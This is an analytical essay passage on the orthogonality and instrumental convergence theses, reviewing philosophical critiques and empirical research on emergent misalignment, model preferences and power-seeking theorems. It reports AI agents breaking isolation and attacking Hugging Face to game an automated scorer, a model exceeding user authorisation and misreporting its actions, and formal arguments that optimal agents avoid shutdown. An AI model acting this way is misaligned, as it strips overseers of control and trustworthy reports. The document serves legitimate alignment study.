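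These mechanisms also direct attention. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen takes a game to last about 60 turns. That makes 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant is called the frame problem. An agent that tried to work out every consequence of its situation before asking which ones mattered would never act. Heylighen concludes that an intelligent agent needs values to decide what to ignore. He adds that a paperclip maximizer could never even list all the obstacles to its plans, which would include rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

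But computers play chess far better than people do, and they don't examine every sequence either. They estimate which positions are promising, and those estimates serve the single goal of winning. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn to notice steel and ignore sunsets. It wouldn't have to foresee every obstacle, any more than a human factory manager does. Heylighen says methods like those of chess programs depend on the particular problem and don't obviously carry over to others. That may be so, but it doesn't follow that only a mixture of human-like values could guide an agent in the wider world.

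Heylighen's argument therefore doesn't affect the weak form, and it would count against the strong form only if a single-minded agent couldn't learn what to ignore. He also disputes the probability claim, arguing that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge and that the probability of one proposing to feed people into a paperclip factory is zero. The frame problem can't establish this prediction about what training produces.

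### Which goals win

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, goes further than Taylor. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that goals change in a particular direction, because among agents that improve themselves and compete in a complicated world, those whose goals promote intelligence will tend to win. If agents converge on any goal, the post argues, it will be intelligence for its own sake, not human morality or paperclips.

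A paperclip maximizer would have two handicaps in such a contest. First, it would have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changed, and reject any redesign that made it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Second, it would have to use resources to make paperclips. An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, emphasised the second handicap and compared giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A small handicap can grow large over time. If two machines start with equal resources, and one's grow by 10% a year while the other's grow by 9%, the first will have more than 9,000 times as much after a thousand years.

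Commenters replied that the strong form was never about selection. One took it to mean that someone who deeply understood intelligence, in a universe without competitors, could build a mind for any goal with little difficulty beyond the complexity of the goal itself. He thought it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others. The post's author answered that people do read the thesis more broadly, and cited a small poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took it to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, calls that reading the hardest to defend.

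The commenters are right that using up resources to make paperclips tells us nothing about how well an agent thinks. A monk who gives away his income will end up poorer than a miser of equal ability. The commenters' argument is weaker about the resources needed to keep the goal. If a paperclip maximizer had to use much of its computing power to keep wanting paperclips, it would be less efficient than a rival with the same resources. Under Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, it would not have to. The post gives reasons to expect this loss of efficiency but doesn't measure it. "More intelligence" may not be an easier goal to keep, either, since an agent can become more intelligent in many ways and would have to decide which of them counted.

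Selection may not favour intelligence either. One commenter pointed out that ants thrive by fitting their surroundings, and that cheap AI systems that copied themselves quickly might crowd out cleverer ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing to rule the universe and that humans could wipe out their habitat on a whim. But which traits succeed depends on the environment. A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives the example of a world that consists only of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating is the better move in any single round but mutual cooperation brings better results over many. Agents there might well converge on cooperation.

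The author thinks the biggest difficulty for his view is that a machine with a stupid goal, such as making paperclips, might only need to win once. If it gained control early and suppressed every rival, no further competition would select against it. He replies that it would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for surprises. But it could do all of that in order to keep making paperclips. He also thinks such a capable machine would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter answered that he knows his own values are an accident of evolution and cares about them anyway.

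Arguments about selection depend on their assumptions about what does the selecting. Heylighen thinks that AI systems survive by being useful to people, so he expects them to be submissive, while the April post imagines them competing for control. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects more generally to treating human evolution as a model for AI training. The animals of one generation together go through many billions of steps of learning, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die, and evolution only slightly changes the traits of the next generation. AI developers can keep what a system has learned. So even if selection would eventually favour intelligence for its own sake, we can infer little from that about the goals of the first very capable systems, which is what the probability claim is about.

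### Exploring in order to win

The April post's author says he would abandon the selection argument if agents that pursue intelligence routinely lost to agents with narrow goals. For a small version of that contest, suppose two agents are learning Minecraft, a computer game in which players dig up materials and build things with them, and we count killing the game's dragon as winning. The first agent is rewarded only for killing the dragon. It starts by pressing buttons at random, never gets near the dragon, and so never learns anything. The second is rewarded whenever it finds something new. It comes across trees, tools, mines and eventually the dragon's lair, and may end up better at killing the dragon than the first agent.

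OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes something similar in other games, where agents earned rewards for encountering things they couldn't predict. At Bowling, one agent outplayed those trained directly on the score, apparently because the scoreboard flashed unpredictably after a strike. At Mario, another discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses, since it could reach new places only by advancing. But in one game the agent tried to prolong play instead of winning, and such agents can also get stuck in front of a source of random noise.

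Research that did include Minecraft supports a more modest conclusion. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) analysed recorded play by seven agents in Minecraft and three Atari games. It measured how varied each agent's observations were, how much information the agent gained and how much influence it had over its surroundings. All three measures correlated more strongly with similarity to human play than with success at the task. *Minding Motivation* (2025) found that rewards for exploring raised an agent's early scores but also changed how it played.

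Yudkowsky replies, as he did about curiosity in science, that a capable paperclip maximizer would explore for as long as it expected more paperclips to result. By the same reasoning, it could put off spending resources on paperclips until it had outgrown its rivals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that a machine needn't value curiosity for its own sake to behave curiously.

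This reply works for an agent that can already plan. An experienced Minecraft player who wants only to kill the dragon will search for caves even if he doesn't enjoy them, because he knows what people find there. The reply doesn't work for a beginner that presses buttons at random, because such an agent has to explore before it can learn why exploring is useful. Rewarding it for exploring is one way to make it explore, and after training its motives might include curiosity as well as a wish to win.

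Yudkowsky's reply therefore assumes a general planner that can serve any goal, and one thing the critics dispute is whether any trained minds are such planners. The reply is a fair defence of the strong form, which is about which agents are possible, not how they learn. But it isn't enough to predict that a system trained to make paperclips would end up wanting nothing else. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" protects an agent's final goal better than it protects the process of pursuing that goal. Still, a paperclip maximizer that came to love exploring might be no less dangerous to people.

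### Agents without final goals

The other critics assume that agents have goals and ask how these relate to intelligence. In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (February 2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people don't have final goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. He thinks people act rationally by taking part in practices such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice includes actions, habits, resources and standards for judging what is done well, and good work by those standards tends to make more good work possible.

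Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. An elegant proof is good in itself, and it may also suggest new theorems and improve other mathematicians' sense of what is worth proving. If mathematicians' final goal were to maximize the number of theorems, we would have to call some of these benefits ends and others means. Grietzer thinks this would misdescribe mathematicians, who promote mathematics by doing it well, as a kind person promotes kindness by being kind. His formula for this is "promote x x-ingly".

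He hopes that an AI system devoted to mathematics in this way would not take over the planet to get more computing power, because conquest is not a way of doing mathematics well. He calls the issue "nuanced" because a practice also needs resources from outside. The same structure might also support worse practices. A gang may have standards of cruelty, admire members who meet them, and teach recruits by treating them cruelly, which seems to be a case of promoting cruelty cruelly. A reader commenting on The Gradient's *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue* objected that, under the theory, no one should impose outside standards on a practice, yet the theory itself applies human standards to machines.

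If Grietzer is right about people, we can't be plotted on Bostrom's graph of intelligence against final goals, and we are poor evidence about the agents that can. But Grietzer grants that agents which maximize a goal may also be a natural kind of agent, so his essay doesn't refute the weak form, and he identifies no handicap that would count against the strong form. His essay bears mainly on the probability claim. How much it affects that claim depends on whether developers can train an AI system to care about a practice as a good mathematician does.

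## What trained AI models show

The arguments so far mostly concern imagined machines. Developers have now trained many real ones, so researchers can check whether behavior and capability change together. Their results can't refute the weak form of the thesis, since one highly intelligent agent with a given goal would prove it for that goal, however many other models behaved well. The results can bear on the strong form if models with bad aims turn out to be worse at other things. They also bear on the probability claim, because these models come from the methods developers use.

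All of this research measures behaviour. Suppose a model tells a diabetic to stop taking her insulin. It might be trying to harm her, imitating a quack, or simply bad at medicine. Researchers have to infer a final goal from what the model does in many situations, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of new examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this effect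 emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training on bad answers in fields other than coding can also cause broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of the model on these answers and then tested them on 44 prompts, mostly about other subjects. When asked for ways to make money fast, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned in this way. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, which were often cartoonish.

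Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests as from the safety-trained version. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't cause misalignment merely by wearing away safety training. They also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. This made the model misbehave broadly, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. They suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

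To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. One of these, which they labelled a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Amplifying this feature made the original GPT-4o start to misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better. Some of the reasoning models even produced written reasoning that described adopting a "bad boy" persona.

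The persona seems to exist in the model before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting it from a model not yet trained to misbehave, and compares the effects of intervening on it and on random directions of the same size. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Amplifying a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, the model has learned many characters from human writing, and a model trained to give bad car advice can learn to do so by playing a character who would give it.

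Both sides of the orthogonality debate can use these results. The models' behavior changed drastically, but their answers stayed coherent. Wang and colleagues also needed just 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Two hundred examples can't have taught the model much about the world, so what it knows and how it uses that knowledge seem fairly separate.

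However, the models' traits did not vary independently. The car-advice model recommended bank robbery, though nobody had trained it to. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn a narrow bad habit and still behave well elsewhere. They didn't find strong runs that behaved better in general while fitting the training examples equally well. This is evidence against the idea that developers can set each of a model's traits separately. It doesn't contradict the strong form of the thesis. It bears mainly on the probability claim, and could count for or against it. If traits change together, a small amount of bad training data can worsen a model's behavior in many areas, and a small amount of good data may broadly improve it.

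The evidence that skill survives fine-tuning is also weaker than it seems. Fine-tuning can damage a model, and a confused model may give harmful advice without any change in its aims. Wang and colleagues screened for incoherent answers, but a model can write coherently and still reason much less well than before. Domingues and colleagues designed a benchmark, or standard set of tests, partly to deal with this problem. It measures capability separately and uses 3,202 items to compare each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. The items cover eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and hostility to humans. The benchmark leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will give more of it.

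The experiments covered eight models and 13 sets of training examples, with one training run for each combination. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts hardly became misaligned. But two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ a lot in what they did wrong. For example, one might have become more deceptive and the other more abusive. So although bad traits tend to appear together, the mix varies between models.

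### Preferences in larger models

A model that plays characters might have no settled preferences of its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

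They then gave every outcome an average score μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the score fluctuates. The model's choices should follow the rule

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If a parrot has an average score of 2 and a goldfish 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the number in the outer brackets is 1, and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If one set of scores predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent in the sense that they fit a single ranking.

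The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller models, and larger models had fewer circular preferences. Choosing at random between each pair would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60% of the time.

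Larger models' preferences also resembled one another more. Critics of orthogonality expect such convergence as intelligence increases, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect it happened because developers train their models on much the same text. A larger model learns that text more thoroughly, so its preferences would come to resemble those of other large models even if intelligence itself had no effect on them. Separating the two explanations would require training equally capable models on very different text.

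Some of the models' shared preferences also look less moral than one would expect if intelligence were leading them towards morality. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's. More encouragingly, larger models tended to disfavour outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, although some capable ones did not. Larger models were also more averse to having their preferences reversed in future, but they were answering a hypothetical question, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that the models actually resist being changed.

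All of this evidence about preferences comes from text, and mostly from models that had to reply with a single letter. Consistent answers might come from consistent goals, or from skill at predicting what a consistent person would answer, a skill we expect to improve as models get larger.

### Errors without a consistent aim

Other researchers have studied models' mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they are a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal at all. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

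error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a mean squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, but its average is correct, so all of its error is variance. A model that outputs 10 and 14 equally often has an average of 12, a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and one half for the third.

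Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family attempted science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder questions take longer, so long and short attempts at the same question were also compared. The longer ones were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent.

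Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As they made the networks larger, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

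Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of advanced AI systems will often look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the paperclip maximizer is a poor model of what usually goes wrong. But they measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even as models become more accurate and less erratic. If a larger model reduced squared bias from 70 to 5 and variance from 30 to 15, its incoherence would rise from 30% to 75%, even though its total error fell from 100 to 20.

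Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with known right answers, and they believe the models' training had aimed at roughly the right target. They acknowledge that if developers train a model towards the wrong target, that mistake could come to dominate as the model becomes more capable. The experiments did not test this case, which is the one that worries people about paperclip maximizers. Variance is also easier to reduce than bias in some settings. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts by o4-mini, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent in the world may be able to check its work, though it can't always try again.

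The two studies are compatible, because a stable ranking of preferences doesn't rule out random mistakes on other tasks.

### Capability without reliable restraint

If intelligence made models more moral, we would expect more capable models to behave better even when their developers did nothing more to ensure it. Comparing one company's successive models doesn't test this, because their training may differ too. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. But it also says it changed the training, from the initial mix of text to the grading during reinforcement learning. Those changes, rather than greater intelligence, may explain the improvement. A fair test would compare models that differed in capability but had the same safety training.

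Some measures may not have improved. The UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Real incidents also provide evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and many of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6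 Sol. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was not involved (Fortune, 2026).

The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that this was the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents already had a way to produce passing answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They worked inventively for days to get around this nonexistent check, which is hard to reconcile with the view that long tasks end in aimless confusion.

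These agents' final goal was not necessarily a high score. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which would be strange for an agent that wanted only its own score. But some of those agents believed they had already ruined their chances, and may have thought they had little to lose. They may have wanted the group to succeed, or they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Finding out how the scorer worked would have been a useful instrumental goal under any of these explanations.

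The record has gaps. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and only a few days on site, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. METR found that these copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had been deliberately misleading.

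In September OpenAI shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a report that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. The new model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Mint describes this as a trade-off between making the model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorised things.

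These cases are evidence against the idea that restraint comes automatically with skill. Persistence makes an agent more useful but also more likely to push past a limit, unless its training gives it a reason to stop. How strongly this evidence supports the probability claim depends partly on what developers' tests catch. OpenAI's tests caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but the July agents attacked another company during a test.

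### Which goals are easier to build?

Bostrom remarked in 2012 that simple goals like calculating digits of pi would be easier to build than "a human-like set of values and dispositions", and he later relied on this remark to argue about which goals an AI is likely to have, rather than which are possible. The remark was reasonable on the assumption that programmers would write the goal themselves, since a program that scores digits of pi might take a few lines, while nobody knows how to write one that scores kindness.

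Developers of language models first train a network to predict an enormous amount of human text, rather than writing down a goal. The network learns to reproduce human manners, opinions and characters because these help it predict what comes next, so human-like dispositions are easy to produce. It would be hard to turn GPT-4o into something that cared only about pi, since even training it to write insecure code changed how it talked about money and humanity. For this first stage of training, Bostrom's remark that an AI with simple goals would be easier to build than one with human-like values and dispositions seems wrong, at least if we judge by behaviour.

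But if language models absorb human values, as Heylighen argued, they evidently absorb bad human dispositions too. And behaving like a kind person doesn't show that a model has kindness as a final goal. Bostrom was unsure that even a digital copy of a human brain would keep that person's motives. There is much less reason to expect human motives in a language model, because its developers train it on what people wrote rather than on the workings of a brain.

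Bostrom's remark may be more accurate for the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, developers again have to specify what counts as success, and they often choose something a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A passing score is a much simpler target than good work, and the July agents went to great lengths to get one. Wang and colleagues found something milder in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models were more inclined to deceive people and sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly malicious.

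## Why different goals can favour the same means

The orthogonality thesis does not by itself imply that any AI will do harm. Under the thesis, a superintelligence could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and it could pursue that goal without harming anyone. To conclude that such a machine would be dangerous, we also need a claim about what it would do to achieve its goal. Bostrom makes such a claim in the second half of his 2012 paper.

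Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If he is right, we can predict part of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal. He expects such predictions to be more reliable for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would help them. The wiki entry *Instrumental convergence* similarly says that two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, which each have their own quirks. However, the engines have the same goal, while Bostrom's agents may have different ones.

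Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", and listed self-protection, self-improvement and acquiring resources among them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. People file tax returns, for example, but few feel an urge to do so.

### What Bostrom expects agents to seek

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to goals that extend into the future. A machine whose goal is for there to be paperclips next year can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. But software can copy itself exactly, so a program may have little reason to protect any particular computer as long as something keeps pursuing its goal. Bostrom therefore considers goal-content integrity, the instrumental aim of keeping one's present final goals, in a sense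 more fundamental than survival. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, denies that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals.

Intelligence and knowledge usually improve an agent's decisions, but they are useful as means only if they change what it does. Suppose a machine has time to dig one of two mines. One holds enough ore for 100 paperclips and the other holds none, but it can't tell which is which. If it guesses, it gets 50 paperclips on average. If it surveys the mines first, it gets 100, so the survey is worth up to 50 paperclips. If it could dig both mines without giving anything up, the survey would be worth nothing.

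Becoming more rational can be useless in the same way. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain has incoherent beliefs. A bookmaker could charge it 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it rains and 60p for a bet that pays £1 if it doesn't, and the agent would lose 20p whatever the weather. But an agent that never bets may have no reason to correct these beliefs. Some agents might even prefer to be less intelligent. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. But Bostrom expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly if its goals are fairly unbounded and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes.

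Better technology lets an agent produce more of what it wants from the same materials, but developing it and learning to use it take resources. A technology that serves some people's goals can also work against other people's. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddite handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose them, since the looms would make their skills obsolete. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which he calls a singleton, would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it shape the world. This would probably include von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves. But even a singleton might avoid a technology that took too many resources or threatened its own stability, just as a world government might avoid inventions that would help rebels.

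People often accumulate wealth to gain status, but Bostrom thinks even a superintelligence with nobody to impress could want far more than enough computers to run on. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into things that serve almost any goal, such as factories, defences or simulated lives. Simulated lives are one way that acquiring resources might lead to suffering. Expansion would also take few resources, because the agent would only need to produce one successful probe, which would then make the others. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to defend the planet or to calculate how best to use it. The argument assumes that the agent has the technology to expand with so few resources and that no one else has already claimed the resources it would acquire.

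### Thirty-two paperclips

An agent with a limited goal may still expand without limit. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if there are 32 paperclips that meet the specification, and 0 otherwise. The agent makes them and is 99% sure that it has succeeded. It then runs a check that would find and correct nine out of ten possible mistakes, which raises its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999. Another such check raises it to 0.9999. The gains get smaller but never reach zero, so the agent keeps checking and acquires more resources to check with.

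Bostrom's example assumes that checking doesn't reduce the agent's utility and that no other action has a higher expected utility. If the utility function deducted 0.0001 for every check, the agent would check twice and stop, since a third check would gain it only 0.00009. Side effects would deter the agent only if its utility function counted them. If the agent took a hospital's electricity to run its tests, patients might die without any reduction in its utility.

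Some risks would matter to the agent even without a deduction. Once it is 99.99% sure of success, further checks can add at most 0.0001 to its expected utility. Suppose seizing a power station carried a one-in-a-thousand risk that people would melt down the paperclips and stop the agent from making more. That risk outweighs the possible gain, so the agent would do better to leave the power station alone. A limited goal doesn't guarantee limited behaviour, but it can leave an agent with very little to gain from a dangerous fight.

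### Theorems about power

Survival, knowledge and resources all give an agent more power to achieve its goals, and several researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. They defined the power of a state s as

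power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it starts. Each step the agent has to wait for a reward multiplies that reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power averages the result over many possible reward functions, so it measures the ability to achieve a range of goals. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

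Suppose a very patient agent can end up in shutdown, room A or room B, and the rewards for these are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only two of the six orders, so in the other four the agent should avoid it. If there were 99 rooms and every reward was different, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the orders. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind and concluded that agents which maximize their average reward would generally prevent us from deactivating them if they could. It is only a conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

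They acknowledge that their results apply to agents that act optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments, and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than assigning them at random. Even in the model, seeking power isn't always optimal. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal.

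### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a result that doesn't depend on this model of rewards. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events with a finite number of outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent has a set of available lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The more varied these lotteries are, the more power the agent has.

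Tarsney imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility and has random goals. These goals don't favour any outcome in advance, and the agent could have any utility function except one that makes it indifferent between all outcomes. Power is weakly convergent if this agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if it will do so with probability 1. He then considers four ways position X could be more powerful than position Y.

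| X compared with Y | Convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and others besides | Strict |
| X extends Y's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| After a relabelling of outcomes, X offers all of Y's lotteries and others besides | Weak |
| After a relabelling of outcomes, X extends Y's lotteries in every direction | Strict |

Money often extends an agent's lotteries in every direction. For example, suppose an agent can back one of three candidates in an election. With a small budget, it can give its candidate a 50% chance of winning and leave the others with 25% each. With a large budget, it can make the chances 80%, 10% and 10%. The large budget is better for the agent whichever candidate it prefers, and also if it only wants one of them to lose.

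Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so positions often cannot be ranked in any of these ways. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On the first path, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. On the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and leave the others with 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first path, where it is certain to be satisfied, rather than the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

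He concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would be tempted by such power unless seeking it meant giving up a great deal or they could already expect to do well without it. If future AI agents live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing it is risky, convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

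### From useful to catastrophic

Other philosophers have found less support for Bostrom. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers an agent with random desires. He finds that instrumental rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or give it more choices later, but he finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts undermine his alarming conclusions.

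Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The argument from existential risk requires a still stronger claim, that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

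One objection is that a misaligned AI would lack such scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be slight, as in a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, and that we need a reason to expect misalignment severe enough for the AI to accept our disempowerment. He also thinks language models understand morality too well to take a badly specified goal literally. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway.

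Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish the catastrophic claim. An agent that avoids shutdown because it wants to save the whales need not want to disempower anyone. The theorem might also suggest an easy remedy. Thorstad imagines adding a place called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it can move between a huge number of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. By the theorem's count, most reward functions would favour going there. If we object that a sensible agent would regard these states as much the same, we can no longer infer much from the number of states.

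Thorstad's last objection resembles the earlier dispute over counting possible goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to these acts, he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to rearrange his values so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have such values.

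The best reply comes from Tarsney, who was answering a 2024 version of Thorstad's criticism. Some of Tarsney's results don't depend on shuffling values. An agent that cares only about outcomes, and isn't indifferent between them all, will want any position that extends its options in every direction, whatever its goals are, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Entering Dreamland wouldn't give an agent all its existing options and more, since it would lose everything outside. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

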